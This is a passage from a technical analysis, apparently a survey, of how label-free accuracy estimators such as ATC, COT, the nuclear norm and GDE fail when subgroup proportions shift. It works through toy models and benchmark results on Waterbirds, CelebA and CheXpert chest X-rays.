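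For example, suppose r ranges from 0.1 to 1.1, w₁ = 5, w₂ = 3, and the majority makes up 90% of the source. The threshold is then a raw score of 1.25, or a confidence of 77.7%.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Score in favour of the true class | 3.5 to 8.5 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 50% |
| Share above the threshold | 100% | 50% |
| Mean confidence | 99.4% | 75.4% |

If the minority grows to 90% of the data, accuracy falls to 55%. ATC estimates 55%, AC 77.8% and DoC 75.8%. When Garg and colleagues simulated their model, ATC's estimates also followed the accuracy as the correlation varied, and AC's and DoC's didn't.

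ATC is exact here because its mistakes in the minority cancel. A quarter of the minority's predictions are wrong but above the threshold, and another quarter are right but below it. The threshold doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones in this group, since a prediction above it is still only 50% likely to be right.

The theorem also has a version for finite samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the estimate is at most

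√(log(8/δ) / (n × minority share of the source))

where n is the number of labelled source examples, provided n is large enough. The denominator is roughly the number of minority examples, because only they determine where the threshold falls. With 5,000 source examples, 5% of them in the minority, the bound at 95% probability is 14 points. Getting it down to 5 points would take about 41,000 examples. This is a worst-case guarantee, and typical errors should be smaller, but even in the ideal case a small minority makes the threshold uncertain.

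### What breaks the result

The proof requires that the classifier make no errors on the majority group and that its confidence on every majority example be above the threshold. Small departures from these conditions produce much larger biases in the minority, because the two groups' biases must cancel on the source data, where the majority is nine times larger.

If annotators mislabelled 2% of the examples in each subgroup of the toy model, majority accuracy would drop to 98%. Minority accuracy would stay at 50%, because the wrong labels would make equal numbers of right answers count as wrong and wrong answers count as right. The source would then have 6.8% errors, so ATC would set its threshold to put 6.8% of the predictions below it. These would still all come from the minority, whose predictions are the least confident, leaving only 32% of the minority above the threshold.

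Now suppose the labels are clean, but 2% of the majority images are so faint that the classifier gets them right with barely more than 50% confidence. These images fall below the threshold and take up part of the 5% that belongs there, so only 32% of the minority is below it and 68% is above.

| | Majority bias | Minority bias | Error of ATC when the minority is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
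| 2% wrong labels | +2 | −18 | −16 |
| 2% faint majority images | −2 | +18 | +16 |

The theory doesn't determine whether ATC's estimate will be too high or too low when the minority grows. High-confidence errors in the majority make it too low, low-confidence correct answers in the majority make it too high, and real data probably contain both.

The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds fails the no-errors condition. It misclassifies 2.7% of images when the subgroups are weighted as in training. The two rare subgroups together make up 5% of those images, and the network's error rate is at most 40% on either, so they contribute at most 2.0 of the 2.7 percentage points. The remaining errors, at least a quarter of the total, are on landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, where the background suggests the correct label.

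The result also depends on nothing changing within a subgroup. Garg and colleagues show that ATC overestimates accuracy if the reliable feature's range shrinks in the target, making c smaller. In the numerical example, the minority's scores range from −2.5 to 2.5 when c is 1.1, but from −2.5 to 0 when c is 0.6. Every minority prediction is then wrong, but half are still above the threshold, so ATC still estimates 50% accuracy for the minority even though the true accuracy has fallen to zero.

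This goes beyond a change in the mix of the two original subgroups, but both could easily happen at once. New data may have more of the difficult species of waterbird, for example, or include species that the source lacked. Su and colleagues compared unseen subtypes with image corruptions, such as blur, that reduced the network's accuracy by the same amount. Mean confidence fell by 17.3 points on average under corruption but only 9.9 under unseen subtypes. ATC uses the share above a threshold instead, but these results suggest that this share would also fall less under unseen subtypes.

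### Confidence within the worst group

If every right answer in every subgroup scored above the threshold and every wrong one below it, ATC would be exact on every mix, and the two kinds of mistake wouldn't need to cancel. The experiments in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* show how far real classifiers are from this. They cover five datasets with known spurious correlations. As the confidence threshold rose and the classifier declined more inputs, average accuracy on the remaining ones rose on all five datasets, but the worst group behaved differently:

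- On CelebA, where the worst group is blond men, accuracy fell as the threshold rose. The more confident the network was about a blond man's hair, the more likely it was to be wrong.
- On Waterbirds, CivilComments and a set of chest X-rays, accuracy in the worst group sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and never rose by much except where few predictions were left.
- On MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs with the spurious negation words, it rose slowly. When the classifier answered only the more confident half of all inputs, accuracy in the worst group went from 65% to 75%. In the second-worst group it went from 77% to 95%.

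The MultiNLI figures show the problem for ATC even where confidence is informative. At the same threshold, a prediction is 95% likely to be right in one subgroup and 75% likely in another. The results were similar when the researchers measured confidence not by softmax probability but by how much the prediction varied as they randomly switched off parts of the network.

They explain the difference with the margin, which equals a prediction's confidence if the prediction is right and the negative of its confidence if it is wrong. Confidence here is half the log of the odds, so a two-class prediction at 50% has zero confidence. If a group's margins have a symmetric distribution of a fairly ordinary shape, such as a bell curve, raising the threshold increases accuracy when the group starts above 50% and decreases it when the group starts below. On CelebA the worst group starts below 50%, which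 meets the theorem's condition for accuracy to fall. The minority in the toy model starts at exactly 50% and stays there at every threshold. On Waterbirds and the chest X-rays, the worst group starts above 50%, but its margins are lopsided, with a longer tail of confident errors, so the theorem doesn't apply.

None of this directly measures ATC's bias, which also depends on how many of the group's correct predictions are below the threshold. The toy model shows that the bias can be zero even when confidence is useless within a group, but only if the group has as many wrong predictions above the threshold as correct ones below it. ATC's fitting procedure doesn't ensure this in a small subgroup of real data.

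Spurious correlations seem to matter a lot to how well ATC works. Yu and colleagues repeated their benchmark on single categories of PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where the subgroups have no strong spurious correlation. ATC ranked the models fairly well, with a rank correlation with true accuracy between 0.74 and 0.88 in all seven categories, but this doesn't measure how close its accuracy estimates were.

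Changing how the classifier is trained can also help. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* tested group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method for minimising the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. The margins in the worst group became much more like the average, and accuracy there rose consistently with the threshold. If the margins had the same distribution in every subgroup, ATC would have the same bias in each. These biases must cancel on the source, so they would all be zero. Real group DRO models only come close to this, and training them requires subgroup labels. Group DRO also produces a different classifier, so it doesn't help someone who has to evaluate an existing one.

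### A controlled test on chest X-rays

Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, tested ATC, AC and DoC on a mix shift they controlled. They used CheXpert Plus, a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays, and trained a network to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. Before training, they added two vertical white bars to the sides of some images so that the bars correlated with the diagnosis. In 80% of the training and validation images, the bars were present if the patient had an effusion and absent if not. In the other 20%, this was reversed.

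The artefact is artificial, but it represents a real problem. Doctors often treat an effusion with a chest tube, and a classifier can learn to look for the tube. It may then miss patients who have an effusion but no tube, who are the most likely to need treatment. The X-ray data in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* had this correlation between effusions and tubes.

Flühmann and colleagues drew test sets of 1,000 images in which the majority's share ran from 0% to 100%. They kept the proportion of patients with an effusion the same as in the validation data, so that a change in class frequencies couldn't affect the results. They drew each test set 50 times and averaged the estimates.

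As the minority's share rose, the classifier became less accurate and all the estimates fell too, but not by enough. They were too high when the minority was more common than in the source, and too low when the majority was more common. ATC did best overall. Flühmann and colleagues think poor calibration on the minority images is the likely reason AC and DoC did worse. They present these results as curves without a table of errors, so ATC's advantage is hard to quantify.

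The signs of the errors are what the subgroup-bias formula predicts for an estimator that matches source accuracy. The minority is 20% of the source, so if the bias is higher on the minority than on the majority, the error is positive when the minority's share is above 20%, zero at 20%, and negative below. If the class balance is the same in both groups, the error also changes linearly with the minority's share, so the overestimate at 100% minority should be four times as large as the underestimate at 0%. Someone who tested an estimator only on mixes with more majority images would see a small underestimate, which looks cautious, and could miss the larger overestimate.

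By the same formula, ATC's better performance here means that its two biases were closer together than those of AC or DoC. In the toy model both of ATC's biases are zero, but here they weren't. The toy model assumes an error-free majority, which is unlikely for this task. Without the artefact, Flühmann and colleagues' network for effusions had an AUC of 0.866, meaning it gave a random patient with an effusion a higher score than a random patient without one 86.6% of the time. Many of these X-rays are evidently hard to read, and the white bars probably don't remove all the errors in the majority.

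Flühmann and colleagues also tested the estimators on X-rays from other collections, which differ in several ways at once. They trained classifiers for three conditions on each of three collections and tested every classifier on the other two. The MAE for accuracy was 6.4 points for both ATC and AC, and 6.8 for DoC. ATC therefore did no better than average confidence here, although it had done better in the artefact test and much better on ImageNet.

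### Separate thresholds for each class

Fitting a separate threshold for each predicted class can improve ATC. In a two-class problem, one threshold is set so that, on the source, the share of positive predictions above it equals the share that are correct. A second threshold is set the same way for negative predictions. In Flühmann and colleagues' tests across collections, this reduced ATC's MAE from 6.4 points to 2.8. It made little difference in the artefact test, because the white bars affected positive and negative predictions similarly.

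They also varied the prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease, from 5% to 95% in test sets of 1,000 images. It was 38% in the original data. This is a mix shift where the subgroups are the two classes. All the estimators performed poorly under it. The ATC and DoC estimates were very close to the truth at 38% but became less accurate as the prevalence moved away from that value, and AC was accurate only where the calibration error was low. Fitting separate thresholds improved the estimates of accuracy and other measures that depend on prevalence, but the errors were still high.

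Separate thresholds for each predicted class can't fully solve this, because the mix of ill and healthy patients within a predicted class changes with prevalence. Suppose a test detects 80% of effusions and correctly clears 80% of patients without one. At 38% prevalence, 71% of its positive predictions are right. At 5% prevalence, only 17% are, although the test is as accurate as before on each kind of patient. A threshold fitted to the old mix therefore has the same weakness within the positive predictions as an ordinary ATC threshold has over the whole population.

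Li and colleagues found a similar limit with ten classes. They trained on a version of the CIFAR-10 image collection in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, then tested on only the two rarest classes. Fitting class-specific parameters reduced the MAE, averaged over several confidence-based estimators, from 27.0 to 21.7 points. An estimate that is off by 22 points still isn't much use for deciding whether to trust a classifier. They advise users to make sure the source and target patients come from similar populations, and say the method generally works best when the class proportions match as well.

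### Adding a distance check

Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, observe that ATC tends to overestimate accuracy under natural changes in the population. To correct this, they measure each target input's average distance to the 25 nearest training examples, using the network's internal representation of the inputs. If that distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the distances in the source validation data, they count the prediction as wrong, however confident it is.

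The check is meant for inputs unlike anything the classifier has seen, and a mix shift doesn't produce such inputs. It is built to reject only about 1% of the source. If B is 10% of the source, the check can reject at most about a tenth of B, even if all the rejected inputs come from B. In the two-subgroup example, the share of B that ATC counts as right would fall from 68% to 58% at best. The estimate on the reversed mix would then be 61.5%, still 7 points too high.

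A very rare subgroup could lose much more. If the subgroup were as small as waterbirds on land, 1% of the source would be most of its images. But the check would reject those images only if they had unusual features in the network. A network that relies on the background may well give a waterbird in a forest features close to those of the thousands of landbirds in forests from its training set, and the check would then accept the image.

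## What do estimators based on class balance, agreement or augmentation assume about subgroups?

AC, DoC and ATC all use the classifier's confidence in each prediction. Some other estimators compare the predictions with the source's class proportions, a second model's predictions, or the predictions for altered copies of the same image. These comparisons can catch confident mistakes that the confidence-based estimators miss, but each one relies on an assumption about the target that a mix shift can make false.

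### Matching the source's class balance

Confidence optimal transport (COT) assumes that the target contains the classes in the same proportions as the source. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, proposed it after noticing that failing classifiers often predict some classes far too often. If half the pictures are of dogs and a classifier labels 70% of them "dog", at least 20% of its predictions must be wrong, however confident it is. COT turns this into an estimate:

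1. Run the classifier on n target inputs and keep the probabilities it gives to every class.
2. Make a pool of n labels in the source's class proportions.
3. Assign each input one label from the pool. The cost is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to that label.
4. Find the assignment with the lowest total cost. The average cost is the estimated error.

For example, suppose the source is half dogs and half cats, and the classifier gives four target pictures dog probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. The pool has two labels of each kind, so the first two pictures get "dog" and the others get "cat". The classifier's probabilities for these labels are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.8, which average 0.7, so COT estimates an error of 30%. AC would estimate 20%, because it in effect gives every picture its most probable label. COT's estimated error is therefore never lower than AC's.

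The thresholded version, COTT, counts large costs instead of averaging all of them. It sets a threshold so that, on held-out source data, the share of inputs with costs at or above it equals the classifier's error rate. The estimated error is the share of target inputs with costs at or above that threshold. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, Lu and colleagues report an MAE of 1.4 points for COTT and 3.2 for COT, compared with 10.3 for AC. Corruption doesn't change which objects are in the photographs, so the class balance really was the same in this test.

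### When the target is a single class

A mix shift usually changes the class balance. In the extreme case, the target contains only one subgroup, and therefore one class. For example, it might contain only waterbirds on land. A classifier that has accuracy a on these images and is completely confident in every prediction labels a fraction a of them "waterbird" and the remaining 1 − a "landbird". Waterbirds appear in 23% of the training images, so COT's pool is 23% "waterbird" and 77% "landbird".

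If a is above 0.23, the pool runs out of "waterbird" labels. COT then has to assign "landbird" to some pictures that the classifier correctly labelled "waterbird", at a cost of 1 each. All the other pictures cost nothing, so

estimated error = a − 0.23

while the true error is 1 − a. If a is below 0.23, the estimated error is 0.23 − a. Lu and colleagues prove the general version of this result: between two sets of fully confident labels, the transport cost is half the sum of the absolute differences in class shares.

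| True accuracy | True error | COT's estimated error | COT's estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 7% | 93% |
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 63% |
| 90% | 10% | 67% | 33% |

Above 23%, each extra point of true accuracy lowers the estimated accuracy by one point, so the estimates rank the models in exactly the reverse order, a rank correlation of −1. The estimate for the 60% model is close to its true accuracy only because the two error formulas happen to cross at an accuracy of 61.5%. COTT gives the same results because every cost is 0 or 1, so any threshold between them counts the same pictures.

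The reversal can happen even when the classifier isn't completely confident. Let p be the probability that the classifier gives to "waterbird". COT assigns the "waterbird" labels to the 23% of pictures with the highest p. If p is close to 1 for those pictures, the estimated error is about the average p over all the pictures minus 0.23. A better classifier gives waterbirds a higher average p, so its estimated error is higher.

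This can also happen when the target contains both classes. Suppose waterbirds on land make up half the target, the other subgroups keep their relative sizes, and the classifier gets all of those other subgroups right. If it is right on 60% of waterbirds on land, the true error is 20% and COT estimates 18%. If it is right on 90% of them, the true error falls to 5%, but COT's estimate rises to 33%.

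The rarer the class is in the source, the more models are affected, and the worst case is a small subgroup of a rare class. If the target contained only landbirds on water, COT would reverse the ranking only among models above 77% accuracy, because landbirds are 77% of the source.

Lu and colleagues list the class-balance assumption as a limitation. They also prove a lower bound on the estimated error for targets where the assumption fails. The bound is half the difference between the predicted and true class shares on the target, minus the difference between the source and target class shares. For waterbirds on land, the first term is at most 50 points and the second is 77, so the bound is negative and rules out no estimate.

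Lu and colleagues also tested COT and COTT with changed class shares and found that both still did well overall, but the changes were mild. With ten equally common classes, their procedure typically moves each class's share by about 4 points, from 10% to perhaps 6% or 14%. Even this raised COTT's MAE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 1.7 to 4.0 points, while the MAE of the entropy version of ATC stayed just above 3. On the standard CivilComments test data, where the class balance also differs from the source, COTT's MAE was 4.7 points, compared with 1.5 for AC. Lu and colleagues attribute this to COTT overestimating the error.

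Giving COT the target's true class balance would solve the problem for waterbirds on land. The pool would then contain only "waterbird" labels, and the estimated error of a fully confident classifier would be 1 − a. But knowing that every picture shows a waterbird means having all the labels. Some versions use other reference proportions. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, use equal shares for all classes, which on waterbirds on land would reverse the order above 50% instead of 23%. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, use the class shares of the training data, as Lu and colleagues do. By the same reasoning, their estimate would become less accurate if the radar began to detect many more objects than it did in training.

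### When the class balance stays the same

COT can also miss errors when its assumption holds. With two classes and fully confident predictions, its estimated error is the difference between how often the classifier predicts "waterbird" and how often waterbirds occur. A landbird labelled "waterbird" adds to the first number and a waterbird labelled "landbird" subtracts from it, so

estimated error = |landbirds called waterbirds − waterbirds called landbirds|

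with both counts given as shares of the target. The true error is their sum, so COT is exact only if all the mistakes go in one direction.

A spurious correlation tends to produce mistakes in both directions. Suppose 23% of the target pictures are waterbirds on land, 23% are landbirds on water, and 54% are landbirds on land. A confident classifier that uses only the background misclassifies every picture in the first two subgroups. It still predicts "waterbird" for 23% of the pictures, so COT estimates an error of zero, although the true error is 46%.

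### Rewarding spread-out predictions

The nuclear norm also uses the classes a classifier predicts, but it compares them with an even spread instead of the source's proportions. Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, noticed that a classifier's predictions bunch up in a few classes when distorted images make it fail. A good classifier should therefore be confident about each image and also use the full range of classes. They write the probabilities as a table P with one row for each of the n images and one column for each of the k classes, and compute

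score = (sum of the singular values of P) / √(min(n, k) × n)

The singular values measure how much the table varies in independent directions. If every row is the same, only one singular value is above zero. The score is highest, at 1, when all predictions are fully confident and evenly divided among the classes. On corrupted ImageNet images, the score accounted for 97.9% of the variation in accuracy on average, compared with 92.4% for ATC.

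Now consider the confident classifier on waterbirds on land again. The "waterbird" column has a 1 in a fraction a of its rows, the "landbird" column has a 1 in the others, and the two never overlap. The singular values are then the lengths of the columns, √(an) and √((1 − a)n), so

score = (√a + √(1 − a)) / √2

This score is highest at 50% accuracy, where the predictions are most evenly spread. It is the same for accuracies of a and 1 − a, so a model that gets 90% of the waterbirds right has the same score as one that gets 10% right.

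The dispersion score has almost the same weakness. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, use the network's features, the numbers it computes just before its final layer. They group the images by predicted class and find the centre of each group. The score is the logarithm of

(m₁d₁² + m₂d₂² + … + mₖdₖ²) / (k − 1)

where mⱼ is the number of images in group j and dⱼ is the distance from its centre to the centre of all the images. For two groups whose centres are a distance D apart, this equals n × a(1 − a) × D².

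| Accuracy on waterbirds on land | Nuclear norm | a(1 − a), the part of the dispersion score that depends on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0.71 | 0 |

A perfect model puts every image in one group, whose centre is also the overall centre, so it gets the lowest possible dispersion score. A larger D could partly offset this, but a model with 90% accuracy would need a D² 2.7 times as large to match the score of one with 60%. In this target, D is the distance between the network's representations of the waterbirds it classifies correctly and those it misclassifies, and there is no obvious reason for that distance to grow with accuracy.

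Deng, Suh and colleagues point out that the nuclear norm assumes the target has no strong class imbalance. They made test sets in which the rarest class had between 0.8 and 0.1 times as many images as the most common one. The nuclear norm worked well down to a ratio of 0.4, but at 0.2 and below it was less reliable than ATC. The ratio is zero in a single-subgroup target.

Balanced classes don't guarantee a useful score either. If a target has equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, all on the wrong background, the background-only classifier gets every one wrong. Its predictions are still split evenly between the two classes, so if it is also fully confident, its nuclear norm is 1, the same as for a classifier that gets everything right.

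Before proposing the dispersion score, Xie, Wei and colleagues showed that the distance between source and target features is a poor guide to accuracy. On two corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, one such distance was almost the same, at 223.4 and 224.0, but accuracy was 61% on the first and 47% on the second. Under a mix shift, the distance grows whether waterbirds on land or waterbirds on water become more common, even though the classifier is much more accurate on the second group.

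### Confidence under other names

MaNo, short for matrix norm, looks similar to the nuclear norm because it also gives a single number for the whole table of predictions. But it doesn't measure spread. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, first turn the raw scores into numbers q that add up to 1 for each image, then compute

score = (average of q⁴ over all images and classes)^(1/4)

With two classes, the score ranges from 0.5, when the model gives both classes equal probability on every image, to 0.84, when every prediction is certain. It does not depend on which class each prediction favours. The fourth power of the score provably falls linearly as a measure of the model's average uncertainty rises.

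MaNo therefore avoids the class-balance problem but still has the problems of average confidence. It assumes that the boundary between two classes runs through a region with few images, so images far from the boundary are usually classified correctly. Waterbirds on land can be far from the boundary but on the wrong side, because the network places them among the landbirds. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, similarly assumes, for another estimator, that mistakes fall mostly on low-confidence inputs.

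On a two-class task, it is also uncertain whether MaNo's score should rise or fall as a network becomes more confident. To limit the effect of overconfidence, MaNo sometimes replaces the exponential in softmax with 1 + z + z²/2, where z is the raw score. If a network gives one class +1 and the other −1, q for the predicted class is 0.83. If it gives them +4 and −4, q is only 0.72, because the square makes the large negative score count as well. Softmax confidence would have risen from 88% to 99.97%, so a more confident network can get a lower MaNo score.

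Meta-distribution energy (MDE) uses a quantity called energy, which combines an input's raw scores into one number:

energy = −T × log(exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₖ/T))

T is a temperature, often 1. Deng, Tu and colleagues test a simpler estimator that averages this energy over the target. Scores of 4 for waterbird and 0 for landbird give an energy of −4.02, and swapping the scores gives the same energy. An estimator computed only from energies therefore can't distinguish a confident correct prediction from an equally confident mistake.

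### Agreement between models

Generalised disagreement equality (GDE) estimates a model's error as the share of target inputs on which two independently trained models disagree. It doesn't use confidence scores, so miscalibration doesn't affect it directly, but the two models need to make partly different mistakes.

With two classes, the models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. Suppose each has an error rate e in some subgroup and both are wrong on a fraction b of it. Then

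disagreement = 2(e − b)

This equals e only if b is half of e, meaning that half of each model's mistakes are also mistakes of the other. If two models are each wrong on 40% of waterbirds on land, GDE is exact when both misclassify the same 20% of these images. If both misclassify the same 36%, they disagree on only 8%, and GDE estimates 92% accuracy when the true accuracy is 60%.

Agreement is an average over inputs, so the subgroup-bias formula applies to it, and GDE's bias in each subgroup is 2b − e. Independent training runs differ in their random starting weights and the order of the data, but they learn from the same images, which contain the same spurious correlation. Shared errors should therefore be most common on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. In the limiting case, two classifiers that use only the background agree on every image, so GDE estimates their accuracy on waterbirds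 on land as 100%, although they get all of those images wrong. Zang and colleagues give the same warning about radar detectors trained on the same data with the same architecture.

Disagreement is also strictly limited when both models are poor. Two models that are each right on 10% of a subgroup can disagree on at most 20% of it, since one of them must be right whenever they disagree. GDE must then estimate at least 80% accuracy. As the models' accuracy falls from 50% toward zero, the largest possible disagreement also falls, so GDE's lowest possible estimate rises toward 100%.

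### Agreement-on-the-line

Agreement-on-the-line uses many models instead of two, and doesn't require disagreement to equal error. Under many kinds of shift, plotting each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy on probit scales often gives points close to a straight line. Probit scales stretch accuracies near 0 and 100% by converting them to points on a bell curve. The agreement between pairs of models often follows a line with the same slope and intercept. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes how to estimate accuracy from this. We can measure agreement without labels, so we can fit the line to agreement and then use it to convert source accuracy into an estimate of target accuracy. With a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.5, a model with 90% source accuracy would get an estimate of about 70%.

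Kim and colleagues also give a condition under which accuracies are known to follow a line exactly. The classifiers must be linear, and each of the two classes must form a bell-shaped cloud of points. The shift can change the distance between the clouds or their width, but not their shape or the direction from one to the other.

Moving from the majority to the minority does change that direction. Suppose there is one reliable and one spurious feature, each with a mean of 1 or −1 and a standard deviation of 1 within a class. Both means have the same sign as the class in the majority, but the spurious feature's mean has the opposite sign in the minority.

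| Features the classifier uses | Accuracy on the majority | Accuracy on the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable only | 84% | 84% |
| Both equally | 92% | 50% |
| Spurious only | 84% | 16% |

The first and last classifiers have the same accuracy on the majority, but one is right on 84% of the minority and the other on 16%, so no function of majority accuracy, linear or otherwise, could predict minority accuracy for both. On probit scales, classifiers that mix the two features in different proportions lie on a circle.

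Real networks show a curve too. *Accuracy on the Curve* (Liang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) compared accuracy on majority and minority subpopulations across many architectures, training settings and training durations. The relation was a "moon shape" instead of a line, and in controlled experiments it became more curved as the spurious correlation in the training data got stronger. Someone could fit a curve instead of a line, but would need minority labels to choose the right curve.

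Irregular agreement between models can sometimes warn that an accuracy estimate is unreliable. Kim and colleagues describe shifts where models with 92 to 95% source accuracy had target accuracies anywhere from 10 to 50%, and their agreement was also irregular. Adapting the models to the unlabelled target data restored the linear trends in both accuracy and agreement. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, it cut the estimation error from 12.0 to 2.3 points. But none of their test sets isolates a mix shift, and agreement could look regular if the models share a shortcut. Models that all rely on the background should agree about as often on waterbirds on land as on landbirds on land. The agreement points would then lie along the diagonal, and the method would predict no loss of accuracy.

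### Altered copies of the same image

Neighbourhood invariance (NI), proposed in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance* (2022), needs only one model. It makes several altered copies of each target input, for example by flipping or cropping a photograph, and measures how consistently the model gives them the same label. If a small, irrelevant change to an image changes the prediction, the prediction was probably unreliable. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that NI remains useful on some shifts where other methods fail.

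Estimating accuracy from invariance to augmentation works only if the augmentations disturb whatever the model relies on. A flipped photograph of a waterbird in a forest still shows a forest, and so do most crops. A network that uses the background will classify these copies as landbirds, so it will have high invariance and low accuracy. A network that uses the bird may even have lower invariance, because a crop can cut off the beak or feet.

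Pasting the bird onto a new background would expose the shortcut, because the first network's predictions would change and the second's mostly wouldn't. But someone would have to suspect the background first and be able to separate the bird from it, so nobody could choose the right alteration for a shortcut that hasn't been noticed.

### Predictions for a worst-group test

Yu and colleagues' benchmark ranks many models on a target that contains only the worst group. The derivations above predict how several estimators should order the models in such a test, at least with two classes and confident models, but the predictions depend on the models' accuracy on that group. The ranges here are for waterbirds on land, and an order is "correct" if better models get a higher estimated accuracy or score.

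| Estimator | Models below 23% | Models from 23 to 50% | Models above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| COT, COTT | correct | reversed | reversed |
| Nuclear norm, dispersion score | correct | correct | reversed |
| GDE | mostly reversed | mostly reversed | depends on how many errors the models share |

If most of the models have accuracy above 50%, COT, COTT, the nuclear norm and the dispersion score should all have negative rank correlations with accuracy. If the models fall on both sides of 50%, the correlations for the nuclear norm and dispersion score should be near zero, while COT's should stay clearly negative. The order could be different on CelebA, where accuracy on blond men started below 50% in the selective classification experiments. The nuclear norm might rank models correctly there, but COT should still reverse their order unless their accuracy is lower than the share of blond people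 in the source.

MaNo and MDE are harder to predict, because how they rank the models depends on whether the better models are also more confident on the worst group. Models that rely heavily on the background could be the most confident, and then the correlation with accuracy would be negative. NI should be high for most models and only weakly related to accuracy. Agreement-on-the-line should mostly reproduce the models' order on the source and greatly overestimate accuracy for the models that rely most on the background.

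## Which estimators fail on Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert?

ODP-Bench, which Yu and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, compares ten label-free estimators on the same 1,444 trained models and 29 target datasets. The three datasets with the lowest average scores are its three subgroup datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays.

For each of these three datasets, the target contains only the worst group, which Yu and colleagues chose in advance based on earlier studies. The targets are 642 pictures of waterbirds on land, 180 pictures of blond men, and 661 X-rays that they describe as showing ill women. This is the most extreme mix shift possible, because one subgroup goes from a small share of the data to all of it.

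They trained 30 models for each dataset, using five random seeds for each combination of two architectures and three sets of pretrained weights. The architectures are ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The pretrained weights were learned from labelled photographs, unlabelled photographs (MoCo) or captioned pictures (CLIP). The table gives the rank correlation between each estimator's scores and the models' true accuracies. For contrast, it includes CIFAR-10-C, whose target images are ordinary photographs with added noise, blur and similar corruptions.

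| Estimator | CIFAR-10-C | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 0.951 | 0.219 | 0.392 | 0.052 |
| DoC | 0.884 | 0.825 | 0.369 | −0.752 |
| COT | 0.980 | −0.960 | −0.922 | −0.786 |
| COTT | 0.990 | −0.883 | −0.825 | −0.853 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.934 | 0.449 | 0.498 | 0.327 |
| Dispersion score | 0.903 | 0.475 | 0.602 | 0.782 |
| MaNo | 0.836 | 0.149 | 0.463 | −0.472 |
| MDE | −0.832 | 0.037 | −0.350 | 0.535 |
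| Agreement-on-the-line | 0.991 | 0.473 | 0.162 | −0.530 |
| NI | 0.818 | −0.194 | 0.027 | −0.786 |
| Average | 0.746 | 0.059 | 0.042 | −0.248 |

Yu and colleagues call an estimator effective on a dataset if its correlation is above 0.7. Nine of the ten estimators meet this threshold on CIFAR-10-C, but on the subgroup datasets only DoC on Waterbirds and the dispersion score on CheXpert do. The dispersion score is the most consistent, with an average correlation of 0.62 across the three subgroup datasets, followed by the nuclear norm with 0.42. DoC has the best single result but also one of the worst, so its success on Waterbirds did not predict its result on CheXpert.

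MDE's correlation is negative on 23 of the 29 datasets, probably because lower energy goes with higher confidence, so a lower score suggests higher accuracy. With the sign reversed, its correlations are 0.832 on CIFAR-10-C, −0.037 on Waterbirds, 0.350 on CelebA and −0.535 on CheXpert. These are close to MaNo's, which makes sense because both mostly measure how confident a model is.

### COT and the missing class

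COT's reversal is the clearest result in the table. Each worst group contains only one class, so COT should rank confident models in reverse order of accuracy when their accuracy is above that class's share of the source data.

That share is about 23% for waterbirds. For blond people in CelebA it is 15%, according to the counts in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026). Ordinary training gave Yang and colleagues worst-group accuracies of 69.1% on Waterbirds and 57.6% on CelebA, well above both shares. If the ODP-Bench models are at all similar, COT should rank nearly all of them in reverse order, which fits its correlations of −0.960 and −0.922, both close to −1.

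Yu and colleagues acknowledge that COT and COTT assume only a small change in class proportions, so testing them on larger changes might be unfair. They included both methods to find out where each one stops working. Including them seems right, since someone with unlabelled images often can't tell whether the class balance has changed. Someone who knew that the target was a single rare class could reverse COT's ranking and get the best ranking on Waterbirds and CelebA, but the same reversal on CIFAR-10-C would turn one of the best rankings into one of the worst.

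### When better models are less confident

DoC falls from 0.825 on Waterbirds to −0.752 on CheXpert. One likely reason is that, with two classes, confidence and accuracy can move in opposite directions when a model is usually wrong. A model that gives the true class a probability of 10% is 90% confident in the wrong answer. As it improves, it first becomes less confident in the wrong answer, and later becomes confident in the right one. Here are five imaginary models, tested on pictures that all belong to the same class.

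| Model | Probability it gives to the true class | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% on every picture | 0% | 90% |
| 2 | 60% on 30% of pictures, 30% on the rest | 30% | 67% |
| 3 | 60% on half the pictures, 40% on the rest | 50% | 60% |
| 4 | 80% on 70% of pictures, 40% on the rest | 70% | 74% |
| 5 | 90% on every picture | 100% | 90% |

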